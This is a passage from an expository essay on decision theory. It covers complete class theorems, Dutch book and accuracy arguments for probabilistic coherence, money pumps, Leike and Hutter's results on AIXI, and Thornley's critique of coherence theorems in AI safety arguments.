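Now suppose that the controller's designers mistakenly type 1 instead of 10 as the loss from running a faulty machine. Everything else is correct, including the controller's belief that the machine is as likely to be faulty as sound. The table gives each rule's expected loss as calculated by this controller, then by the true figures, and then by a second controller that has the right losses but believes the machine is sound with probability 10/11.

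| Rule | Entered loss, even odds | True loss, even odds | True loss, 10/11 sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0.5 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Always stop | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.55 |
| Stop only on an alarm | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.09 |
| Run only on an alarm | 2.4 | 6 | 4.36 |

The controller with the typing mistake always runs the machine, because it calculates an expected loss of 0.5 for doing so and 0.6 for obeying the alarm. The true expected loss of always running the machine is 5, which is worse than never running it and more than three times the 1.5 from obeying the alarm.

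The second controller makes the same choice for a different reason. Apart from rounding, every number in the last column is 20/11 times the corresponding number in the first, so the two controllers rank all four rules, and all lotteries over them, in the same order. This is the earlier rescaling with k = 10. Multiplying the entered losses in the faulty state by 10 restores the true figures, and dividing that state's weight by 10 changes even odds to odds of 10 to 1.

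Always running passes a dominance test under both sets of losses. Its risks are (0, 1) with the entered losses and (0, 10) with the true ones, and in both cases no other rule has zero risk if the machine is sound. An inspector who had the correct losses but checked only whether some rule does better in every state would therefore approve the controller. To find the problem, the inspector would also need to know that faults are as common as sound machines, and then compare the expected losses of 5 and 1.5.

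A bigger mistake could have been easier to catch. If the designers had reversed every sign, the controller would run only on an alarm, and the inspector would see at once that this rule is dominated under the correct losses. Small mistakes may do no harm, since the controller would obey the alarm at even odds for any entry between 1.25 and 20. An entry is dangerous when it is wrong enough to change the rule but the new rule is still best in some state.

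Good behaviour doesn't prove that the settings are right, either. Suppose a controller has the mis-entered loss of 1 and also wrongly believes that the machine is faulty with probability 10/11. The two mistakes cancel, so it makes the same choices as a controller with the right loss and even odds. If only its belief were corrected, it would start running the machine through every alarm. Evidence about how often machines fail might cause this, because it can correct the belief without changing the loss that the designers entered.

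### What else would separate beliefs from losses

Theories that derive probabilities from choices have long had this problem. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage derived a prior and a utility function from axioms about an agent's preferences, and the prior is supposed to be unique. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, its uniqueness depends on an unstated assumption that a given consequence has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this assumption, and no choice the agent makes could confirm it. Without it, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences.

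In *A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior* (1987), Herman Rubin looked for axioms weak enough to allow consistent choices that weren't Bayesian. His axioms still implied Bayesian behaviour, but they didn't separate the utility from the prior.

*State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) uses an example about currencies to show why it is hard to settle the matter by measuring beliefs with something whose value supposedly doesn't depend on the state, such as money. In a simplified version, someone is indifferent between winning a dollar if a certain party wins an election and winning a dollar if it loses. If a dollar is worth the same to this person either way, they must think the party has a probability of 1/2 of winning.

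Suppose a person is indifferent between receiving a dollar if a party wins an election and receiving a dollar if it loses. If the dollar has the same value either way, their probability p of a win is 0.5. But suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen if the party wins and 150 yen if it loses. The person is then also indifferent between 100 yen if it wins and 150 yen if it loses. If the yen has the same value either way, 100p = 150(1 − p), so p is 0.6. Both probabilities fit the same bets, so the bets can't show which currency is the right measure.

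Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, proposed also collecting the agent's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and required its actual preferences to be consistent with them. Because the hypothesis fixes the belief, a difference in choice must come from the losses. We could ask both of the controllers that always run the machine what they would do if the probability of a fault were 1/2. The one with the mis-entered loss would still always run it, while the one that was too confident in the machine would obey the alarm.

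That seems to be the right question, but it is about a hypothetical case, and the answer is useful only if it reflects how the controller would really choose. Someone who can read the controller's settings doesn't need to ask, but someone who can only watch it work can't tell which diagnosis is right, because its choices fit both.

### Widening the list of states

The list of states is a further assumption, and changing it can allow a prior to justify choices that none could justify before. No belief about the unknown urn's contents could justify the earlier preference for a 49% chance of winning with a known urn over a bet on either colour from an unknown one. But the person may also suspect that the experimenter will rig the unknown urn after hearing the bet. If they otherwise consider both colours equally likely, giving this a probability of just over 2% lowers their chance of winning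 with that urn below 49%, which justifies the preference.

In *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, Grabiszewski (2016) credits Kadane with explaining urn experiments by adding states, and proves a general result. Suppose an agent can consistently rank a finite set of options that includes, for each consequence, an option that yields it for certain. If the agent always ranks an uncertain option strictly between the best and the worst of its possible consequences, then the agent maximises expected utility under some list of states and some prior. An experimenter can guard against such reinterpretations by adding bets that test whether the agent takes the extra states seriously. The original experiments have only a few choices to explain, so one can nearly always add another state to explain them.

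Longer lists of states weaken dominance in the same way. A dominating rule must do at least as well as its rival in each new state, so, ties aside, adding states can only make dominance rarer. For example, running only when the alarm sounds became admissible once the list included a sensor wired backwards.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. Its prior gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI chooses its actions to maximise expected reward, with later rewards counting for less.

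Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy (a decision rule for a whole sequence of actions) does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is admissibility with environments as the states and reward in place of loss. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy, including those that pass up every opportunity for reward, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal, which seems reasonable, but the condition excludes no policy in that class.

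Suppose, for contradiction, that one policy, the challenger, dominates another, the defender. Then there is some history of actions, observations and rewards after which they first choose differently in a way that affects the reward. Consider an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the next action is the defender's and 0 forever otherwise. The defender does better than the challenger in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is always in the class because its program needs to contain only a finite history and one action, even if no program can compute the defender's full policy.

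Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Each favors a particular policy, which can be any policy at all, just as the sound machine favors always running and a true value of 3 favors always answering 3. The controller's list had only two states, and neither favored running only on an alarm. But a class that contains every computable environment contains, for every policy and every challenger, a buddy environment that favors the policy over the challenger.

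The result still holds if the class is narrowed to all finite-state environments, because the environment in the proof needs only finitely many internal states. Dominance can exclude a policy only after someone has removed the environments that would reward it, and choosing which to remove requires some view of what the actual world is like.

Requiring a prior to give every computable environment positive probability doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior for any computable policy. They take an ordinary prior over all computable environments and add one more environment with, for example, a hundred times as much weight as all the others combined. This environment behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. The agent therefore expects less than 1% of the maximum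 reward from any departure, and it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Following the policy produces the same observations whether or not departures are really punished, so the agent never learns whether they are.

With a suitable prior of this kind, even doing nothing earns an expected reward arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter also describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, for an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2.

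## Dutch books: what safety from sure loss requires of beliefs

The complete class theorem starts from an agent's choices and finds a prior that would justify them. Dutch book arguments start from the agent's degrees of belief, or *credences*, and treat them as prices. If the controller's credence that the machine is sound is 0.6, it regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the machine is sound and nothing otherwise, and it will buy or sell the bet at that price.

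Suppose the controller's credence that the machine is faulty is also 0.6. A bookmaker can then sell it a bet on each state for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so the controller gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whether the machine is sound or faulty. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker could buy the two bets from the controller for 80 cents and collect $1. The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the machine in either case.

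Ramsey (1926) stated this idea in a single sentence of *Truth and Probability*, writing that someone whose credences broke the laws of probability could have a book made against him "by a cunning better". Later writers proved this claim as a theorem and then had a long dispute about what the theorem proves.

### A book for each axiom

If a set of prices violates the probability axioms, there are bets at those prices that together lose in every state. This is the Dutch book theorem. Hájek proves it one axiom at a time in *Dutch Book Arguments*, and the controller can illustrate each step.

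- **Probabilities are never negative.** A controller with a credence of −0.1 in a fault values a bet on a fault at minus 10 cents, so it will pay someone 10 cents to take the bet. It has then lost 10 cents, and it owes a further dollar if the machine is faulty.
- **A certain truth has probability 1.** If the controller's credence in "the machine is sound or faulty" is 0.9, it will sell for 90 cents a bet that must pay $1. If the credence is 1.1, it will buy that bet for $1.10.
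- **The probabilities of incompatible claims add up.** Suppose a fault can lie in the motor or the brake but not in both, and the controller's credences are 0.2 for the motor, 0.3 for the brake and 0.4 for "motor or brake". It will buy the two separate bets for 50 cents and sell the combined bet for 40. Anything it collects on the separate bets it must pay out on the combined one, so it never recovers the 10 cents. If its credence in the combined claim were 0.6, the bookmaker would reverse all three bets.

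The pair (0.6, 0.6) must break one of the last two axioms. If the controller's credence in "sound or faulty" is 1, it doesn't equal the sum of the two separate credences, which is 1.2. If that credence is 1.2 instead, the controller gives a certain truth a probability above 1.

### Every probability assignment is safe

The theorem alone gives no reason to obey the axioms, because obeying them might not prevent a sure loss. Hájek compares this to the fact that everyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to follow the rule if its followers die too. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices loses in every state.

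Each bet has an expected gain of zero by the agent's own probabilities, so any finite collection of them does too. A collection that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists.

This proof does not depend on where the probabilities came from or how well they fit the world. A controller that is 99% sure that a faulty machine is sound is safe from Dutch books, but someone who knows about the fault can still take its money. That person can sell it a bet that pays $1 if the machine is sound, for 99 cents, and buy from it a bet that pays $1 if the machine is faulty, for 1 cent. The controller will lose $1.98. This is not a Dutch book, because the controller would have gained 2 cents if the machine had been sound. The incoherent controller, with credences of 0.6 in soundness and 0.6 in a fault, would lose only $1 on the same pair of bets at its own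 prices.

The second axiom does require some particular beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes versions of the axiom that give probability 1 to the tautologies of elementary logic, to all logical truths, or to all necessary truths. The stricter versions rule out a credence of 0.9 in Fermat's Last Theorem, even for someone who has never heard that it has a proof, because that person will sell for 90 cents a bet that is certain to pay $1. Coherence can therefore require many mathematical beliefs, but necessary truths hold in every state, so the controller could believe them all and still not know which state it is in.

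### Changing beliefs after evidence

All these bets take place at one time, so an agent can avoid a sure loss on them and still hold one coherent set of credences today and an unrelated one tomorrow. *Conditionalisation* is the rule that an agent's new credence in a claim should equal its old credence in that claim given what it has just learned. The controller followed this rule earlier when it raised its credence in a fault from 0.3 to about 0.63 after an alarm. David Lewis devised a betting argument for the rule, and Paul Teller first reported that argument in 1973.

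Suppose the controller plans to move its credence only to 0.5. Before the sensor responds, the bookmaker sells the controller three bets, each at a price that is fair by the controller's current credences. If the alarm sounds, the bookmaker buys back the first bet for $50, because the controller's credence that the bet will pay $100 is now 0.5.

| Bet | Price | Return on silence | Return on an alarm |
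|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if the alarm sounds and the machine is faulty | $24.00 | $0 | $50.00 |
| $63.16 if the sensor stays silent | $39.16 | $63.16 | $0 |
| $13.16 if the alarm sounds | $5.00 | $0 | $13.16 |
| Total | $68.16 | $63.16 | $63.16 |

The controller loses $5 either way. The first two bets together form a bet on a fault that costs $63.16, with a full refund if the sensor stays silent. After an alarm, the controller sells this bet back for less than it paid, and the third bet spreads the bookmaker's profit over both outcomes. If the controller planned to move above 0.63, the bookmaker would reverse the bets. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who plans to conditionalise is safe from such a strategy.

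Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker has no strategy that guarantees a profit unless the controller has committed in advance to a rival rule. Hájek replies that a bookmaker could still find the right bets by luck, and the loss would be just as sure. Still, the Dutch book argument seems to me much stronger against a policy of departing from the rule than against someone who simply changes their mind.

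The argument also assumes that the agent will learn exactly one item from a list of mutually exclusive possibilities. Dmitri Gallow showed that agents who conditionalise can be vulnerable to a Dutch book when the possibilities overlap. Suppose the controller thinks it equally likely that the machine is sound, has a worn belt or has a broken motor. A technician will truthfully rule out either "sound" or "broken motor". Conditionalising on either report raises the controller's credence in a worn belt from 1/3 to 1/2. A bookmaker who foresees this buys a $1 bet on a worn belt from the controller for 33 cents before the report and sells it back for 50 cents afterwards.

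The controller can avoid this by conditionalising on the technician having given this report rather than the other one. If the technician picks at random when the belt is worn, the credence in a worn belt then stays at 1/3. But the controller can't learn from the betting argument how the technician picks. The argument also doesn't guarantee that evidence will be certain. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for uncertain evidence. If the controller half-hears the alarm and becomes 70% confident that it sounded, it should average its credences in a fault given the alarm and given no alarm, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives about 0.47.

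David Christensen doubts that a clash between earlier and later credences must be a fault. If Jack's credence in rain is 0.3 and Jill's is 0.4, a third person can buy a $1 bet on rain from Jack for 30 cents, sell one to Jill for 40 cents, and keep the difference. Jack and Jill lose money as a pair, yet neither has been inconsistent. Christensen sees no more irrationality in one person holding different opinions on Monday and Tuesday. Defenders answer that an agent who plans the change in advance in a sense holds both opinions on Monday.

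Even if the argument succeeds completely, it fixes only how credences change. A controller whose credence in a fault goes from 0.05 to 0.17 on an alarm obeys the rule as well as one whose credence goes from 0.3 to 0.63. A controller that is still 99% sure after the alarm that there is no fault may also have conditionalised correctly, from an initial credence in a fault of about 0.25%. Ramsey considered working backwards in this way from a person's present credences to the initial ones that would have produced them. He called the issue of which initial credences are logically justified "a meaningless question". He expected natural selection to have produced the initial credences that humans actually have, with a general tendency to favour simpler alternatives.

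### Refusing the bets

An agent who sees a Dutch book coming can decline to bet. Most people never meet a bookmaker of the required kind, and the bare possibility of meeting one is a poor reason to revise one's beliefs. Hájek notes that anyone who goes to Venice faces the possibility of a painful death there, and that this is hardly a reason to avoid the city.

An agent can also refuse bets systematically, by quoting a lower price for buying a bet than for selling it. Cedric Smith showed in 1961 that such an agent can avoid sure loss without obeying the probability axioms. At the extreme, an agent that never pays anything for a $1 bet and never sells one for less than $1 is immune to every Dutch book, but it has no opinion to act on.

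Hájek raised another difficulty, which he calls the "Czech book". The controller with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 sells bets at the same prices at which it buys them. A generous bookmaker could therefore buy both bets from it for $1.20, collect $1, and leave it 20 cents richer in every state. If exposure to a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, exposure to a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to be incoherent.

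His answer is to let agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent agents can then have sure gains too. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will buy the two bets at 40 cents each, paying 80 cents for a guaranteed dollar. But coherent agents still never accept a set of bets that loses in every state, so incoherence adds the risk of a sure loss without adding the opportunity for a sure gain.

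Prices can also be a bad guide to credences. Ramsey thought the betting method "fundamentally sound" but inexact, because money matters less to people the more they have, because some people enjoy betting and others hate it, and because the offer of a bet may change the opinion it was meant to measure. He suggested measuring belief by other kinds of action. Suppose a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right, and sees someone half a mile away who could confirm it. The further the traveller would walk to ask, the less sure they must be. If arriving at the right place rather than the wrong one is worth 10 units, and the traveller would accept at most 2 units of inconvenience to ask, their credence is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

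Most Dutch books need several bets, and so assume that the bets' values to the agent add up. However, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. Restating the stakes in utility helps, but the usual definition of utility already requires the agent's preferences to obey axioms from which probabilities follow.

Brian Hedden found a more basic assumption in the pricing rule. To price a bet on soundness at 60 cents, the controller must take its chance of losing to be 0.4, but its credence in a fault is 0.6. With that figure, the bet offers a gain of 40 cents with weight 0.6 and a loss of 60 cents with weight 0.6, or −12 cents in total, so the controller will refuse it. Its break-even price for each bet is 50 cents, and nobody can make a book against it at those prices. The standard argument therefore assumes that credences in a claim and its negation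 add up to 1, which is part of what it was supposed to show.

### Inconsistency rather than loss

Many philosophers reply to the first of these objections that the bookmaker is only a dramatic device. They can cite Ramsey, who objected to incoherent credences because they would make a person's choices depend on the precise form in which the options were offered. A pair of bets that covers both states is worth exactly $1, since exactly one of the bets must pay. The controller values that dollar at $1.20 when it is offered as two bets, but at $1 when it is offered directly. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". The controller can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and a friendly bookmaker can turn it into a gain, but the two valuations conflict whether or not anyone exploits them.

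This reply still depends on a connection between credences and the value of bets, so it doesn't answer Hedden's point or solve the problem with adding bets up. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, Wolfgang Schwarz tries to isolate the beliefs by imagining someone who shares the incoherent agent's credences but cares only about getting as much money as possible from the bets. This person takes an avoidable sure loss. Schwarz reasons that wanting money is not irrational, so the fault must lie in the beliefs. Christensen made a similar argument about "simple agents" who value only money. In response to Christensen, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the example shows a fault in the beliefs and preferences together, and that the same beliefs might be harmless alongside other preferences.

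Mahtani's definition of incoherence, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, is closer to ordinary logic. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if its members can't all be true under any interpretation of their words. Similarly, Mahtani calls an agent incoherent if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. An agent with credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation fails this test, whether the claim is about machines, rain or elections. A credence of 0.99 in a falsehood passes, because the same bet would win under many other interpretations of the claim. This seems to me the clearest account of what a Dutch book detects, since the test doesn't depend on what the beliefs are about.

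### Accuracy instead of money

Another answer to the objections does not use bets. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce, building on a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, argued that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. The loss is now the squared error from the coin-forecasting example, summed over the agent's claims.

By this measure, credences of (0.6, 0.6) in "sound" and "faulty" have an error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 in either state. Credences of (0.5, 0.5) have an error of 0.50 in either state, so they dominate the first pair.

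The proof is geometric again. If we plot the two credences as a point, perfect accuracy is (1, 0) when the machine is sound and (0, 1) when it is faulty. The coherent pairs form the segment between these two points. The point on the segment nearest to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the controller's squared distance to each end by the square of the step's length, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With more states, the coherent credences form a convex set with a corner for each state, and moving to the nearest point of the set reduces the error in every state.

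Coherent credences are never dominated, because a coherent agent expects its own credences to have less squared error than any others, as with the coin forecasts. This holds for every probability assignment, as does the converse Dutch book theorem.

The coherent pair (0.99, 0.01) has an error of only 0.0002 if the machine is sound, so (0.5, 0.5) can't dominate it. If the machine is faulty, its error is 1.96, nearly four times that of the incoherent (0.6, 0.6). Making an incoherent pair coherent also does little to correct a mistaken belief. The nearest coherent pair to (0.9, 0.3) is (0.8, 0.2). If the machine is faulty, switching to that pair lowers the error only from 1.30 to 1.28, and the controller still thinks the machine is probably sound.

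The result also depends on how we measure error. Suppose there are three possible states, and we add up the absolute errors without squaring them. Credences of 1/3 in each state have a total error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever state is actual. Credences of 0 in all three are incoherent, since one of the states must be actual, but their total error is only 1. Under this measure, an incoherent set of credences dominates a coherent one. Joyce therefore has to argue that some measures of inaccuracy are illegitimate, so the loss function is in effect still an input to the argument.

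### Ramsey's two logics

Ramsey didn't think that consistency was enough. He divided logic into a "lesser logic" of consistency, which included both formal logic and the theory of probability, and a "larger logic" of discovery. The lesser logic doesn't determine whether a man should expect to draw a white ball or a black one from an urn. His original expectations, Ramsey wrote, may "within the limits of consistency be any he likes". The lesser logic requires only that if he has certain expectations, he also has certain others.

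He even doubted that consistency is always an advantage, since "it may well be better to be sometimes right than never right". He thought people want their beliefs to agree with the facts as well as with one another.

The larger logic evaluates habits of forming beliefs by how often they lead to truth. Ramsey's example is a person who sees a yellow toadstool and infers that it is unwholesome. Given that the person will treat all yellow toadstools alike, the best credence is the proportion of them that are unwholesome. If that is 80%, a habit that produces a credence of 0.8 is good and one that produces 0.1 is bad, although a coherent person could have either. By this standard, the grounds for criticizing a controller's credence of 0.99 that a faulty machine is sound are the record of similar machines, or the record of whatever habit made the controller so sure.

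Ramsey considered induction, the practice of expecting observed patterns to continue, another such habit. Someone without it breaks no rule of formal logic or probability, and nobody could prove to them that they were wrong, but they would be much less likely to have true opinions. Ramsey admitted that we know this only by induction, and compared it to checking our memory, which also requires relying on memory.

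De Finetti reached the betting argument independently of Ramsey. He identified an agent's degrees of belief with the odds at which it would bet, and introduced the word "coherent" for credences that are safe from a Dutch book and "incoherent" for those that are not. He held that there is no objective probability for a credence to match, so a coherent opinion about a single event could be unlucky but not wrong. He and Ramsey agree that the betting argument permits the controller's 0.99, but they differ over whether logic, in some wider sense, provides any further basis for assessing it.

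De Finetti also rejected *countable additivity*, an extension of the axioms that would have narrowed the choice of opinions, and so did Savage. Countable additivity requires probabilities to add up over infinite lists of exclusive possibilities as well as finite ones. It rules out being equally confident in each ticket of an infinite lottery. If every ticket has probability 0, the sum is 0, although one ticket is sure to win. Any larger equal probability would make the sum infinite. There is a Dutch book against someone who is equally confident in each ticket, but it needs infinitely many bets, which nobody could place and settle.

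### Attempts to get more out of a book

Some philosophers have used Dutch books to defend more specific demands. The mildest is Abner Shimony's *strict coherence*, which reserves probability 1 for claims that the evidence logically entails. A controller that is certain that the machine is sound will pay $1 for a bet that returns at most $1, so it can break even or lose but can't gain. This is another form of the problem of zero priors from the complete class theorem. The argument for strict coherence needs a further premise, that an agent shouldn't risk a loss even in a state to which it gives probability 0. Hájek answers that a person who is certain can consistently ignore that risk, and that an omniscient God would violate strict coherence.

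Deference to known chances is a more substantial demand. Suppose the controller knows that a sound machine sets off the alarm with a chance of 0.2, but its credence that this will happen is 0.5. It will pay 50 cents for a $1 bet on a false alarm and, given the known chance, lose 30 cents on average. This is not a Dutch book, because the controller gains 50 cents if the alarm rings. To fault the credence, we have to replace "loses in every state" with "loses on average according to the chances". But the bet is fair by the controller's own credences, so the argument works only if chances should overrule credences, which is what it was meant to justify.

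Van Fraassen's *Reflection* principle requires agents to defer to their own future opinions. If an agent supposes that its credence in a claim will be 0.8 tomorrow, then on that supposition its credence today should also be 0.8. Anyone who violates the principle is vulnerable to a Dutch strategy, yet some violations are clearly sensible. Christensen imagines a man who has taken a drug that will make him believe, within the hour, that he can fly. He shouldn't start believing it now because of that forecast. William Talbott describes a woman who remembers eating spaghetti last night. She expects that in a year she will have forgotten, and that her credence that she ate spaghetti that night will be only 0.1, because she eats it about one day in ten. The principle is reasonable when the future opinion will be better informed than the present one, and whether it will be is a question of fact.

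Hitchcock argues for a specific numerical answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

Suppose she answers 1/2. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells her a $15 bet that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a $10 bet that pays $20 if it landed heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 on the first bet and gains $10 on the second. If it lands tails, she gains $15 and then loses $10 twice. She loses $5 either way, and Hitchcock concludes that her credence should be 1/3.

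The argument starts from the known fairness of the coin, a fact about the world that doesn't follow from coherence. It also requires a rule about which books count. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that there is also a book against the answer 1/3, which Hitchcock sets aside because the bookmaker would need to know what day it is. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb object that Beauty's odds and her credence can reasonably differ in this case, because the number of bets she makes depends on how the coin lands.

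## Coherent preferences: money pumps and the description of outcomes

Dutch book arguments are about beliefs, so an agent with coherent credences can still rank outcomes in a circle or be unable to rank some of them. The complete class theorem is about choices, but it starts from a table of losses, so it assumes that the agent has already assigned a number to every outcome. Showing that an agent's preferences must fit such numbers requires a further argument.

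John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem on this subject in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
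- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. Only the zero point and the unit of that function are arbitrary.

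The controller's loss of 5 for stopping a sound machine could come from preferences in this way. Suppose a breakdown has a loss of 10 and a normal day has a loss of 0. If the controller is indifferent between losing a day's output for certain and taking a 50% chance of a breakdown, then lost output has a loss of 5. The axioms also permit a controller that would accept at most a 20% chance of a breakdown to save the output, and for that controller lost output has a loss of 2.

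An agent that violates an axiom is not an expected-utility maximiser, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent loses anything as a result. Money pumps are supposed to show that violating an axiom leads to a loss.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A passenger prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Suppose the passenger will pay a $10 taxi fare to get from any of these cities to the one they prefer. Starting in San Jose, the passenger pays $10 to reach San Francisco, $10 to reach Oakland and $10 to return to San Jose, and ends up in the same place with $30 less.

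A passenger who thinks ahead may escape. If the driver will offer each ride only once, the passenger can work out that a ride to Oakland will lead to another to San Jose. The real choice in San Francisco is therefore between staying and returning to San Jose, so the passenger stays, having paid $10 for a worthwhile trip.

The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a money pump that works even on someone who foresees the later offers. In a taxi version, the driver first offers to take the passenger to San Jose for $10. If the passenger declines, the driver offers a free ride to Oakland. If the passenger declines that too, the driver offers a free ride to either San Francisco or San Jose.

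At the last stage the passenger would choose San Francisco. Declining Oakland would therefore mean ending up in San Francisco, so the passenger would accept Oakland. Declining the first offer would then mean ending up in Oakland, so the passenger pays $10 for San Jose instead. But the passenger could have had San Jose for free by declining both offers and choosing it at the last stage.

Violating independence can also cost money. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, but prefers a ticket with a 50% chance of coffee to one with a 50% chance of tea. They start with the tea ticket and pay a cent to exchange it for the coffee ticket. If the ticket wins, they pay another cent to exchange the coffee for tea. They end up with tea or nothing, as they would have without trading, but have lost one or two cents.

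Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps gives a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. The arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so much of the case for the axioms depends on whether there is a good money pump for completeness.

### Thornley's objection

Some writers on AI safety have used these results to predict how advanced AI will behave. They reason that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and that a sufficiently advanced AI won't pursue dominated strategies, so it will maximise expected utility. They often cite "coherence theorems" for the first premise. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined these theorems and found that none of them implies that premise.

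| Result | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that obey certain axioms | The agent maximises expected utility |
| Dutch book theorems | Credences used as betting prices | Credences that avoid sure loss obey the probability axioms |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms | Degrees of belief work like probabilities |
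| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | Undominated rules are Bayes-optimal |

Only the complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, and it assumes completeness and transitivity, two of the axioms in dispute.

Thornley distinguishes two ways an agent can lack a preference between two things. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. The second case is a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out. Thornley therefore argues that completeness isn't trivial, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly criticizes utility functions as models of people because they neglect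 the possibility that some human values are incommensurable.

The simplest pump against a gap, which Thornley credits to Ruth Chang, uses two trades. The agent owns the egg. A dealer offers the album in exchange for the egg, and then offers the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent has no preference against either trade, so it may accept both, in which case it has the egg again but is a dollar poorer.

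But the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both trades, since it could keep the album at the second step without acting against any of them. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option if the agent strictly prefers one it has already turned down. The policy blocks every pump of this type. Here, the agent won't accept the egg minus a dollar after giving up the egg.

The policy also never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, provided that strict preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee its trades and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and now faces B and C. The policy could require the agent to act against a strict preference only if it ruled out B, because X is better, and allowed C, although the agent prefers B to C. But by transitivity X is then better than C as well. Both remaining options are worse than X, so an agent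 with foresight would have taken X.

Gustafsson has another pump in which an agent's preferences do compel it towards a loss at every step. It relies on a principle called decision-tree separability, according to which only the options still ahead determine whether a choice is rational, so the agent can't object to the egg minus a dollar on the grounds that it used to have the egg. The principle may be reasonable as a claim about rationality, but a prediction about AI depends on a different claim, that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down, and a system with gaps has a good reason not to ignore them.

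The exact policy matters because a policy can block the pump and still miss a gain. John Wentworth had earlier suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers, which also blocks Chang's pump. But if the dealer offers to swap the agent's egg for the album, and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, Wentworth's agent refuses the first trade and misses the dollar.

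### Replies to Thornley

In comments on Thornley's post, Charlie Steiner and Lucius Bushnaq argued that decision theory is about behaviour, and that an agent following Thornley's policy behaves as if it had complete preferences. After giving up the egg, it refuses the egg minus a dollar, just as an agent that preferred the album would. Thornley agreed that after a long and varied enough series of choices, the agent would behave as if all its preferences were complete, but replied that it might not face such a series for a very long time, if ever. In the meantime, its behaviour could be quite different from a maximiser's.

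Another commenter found a flaw in the policy itself. Suppose the agent turns down $10 in favor of a ticket with an equal chance of paying $30 or nothing, and the ticket loses. If someone then offers $9 for the worthless ticket, the policy forbids the agent to accept, because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. Thornley amended the policy so that it applies only when the agent has learned nothing relevant since turning the option down.

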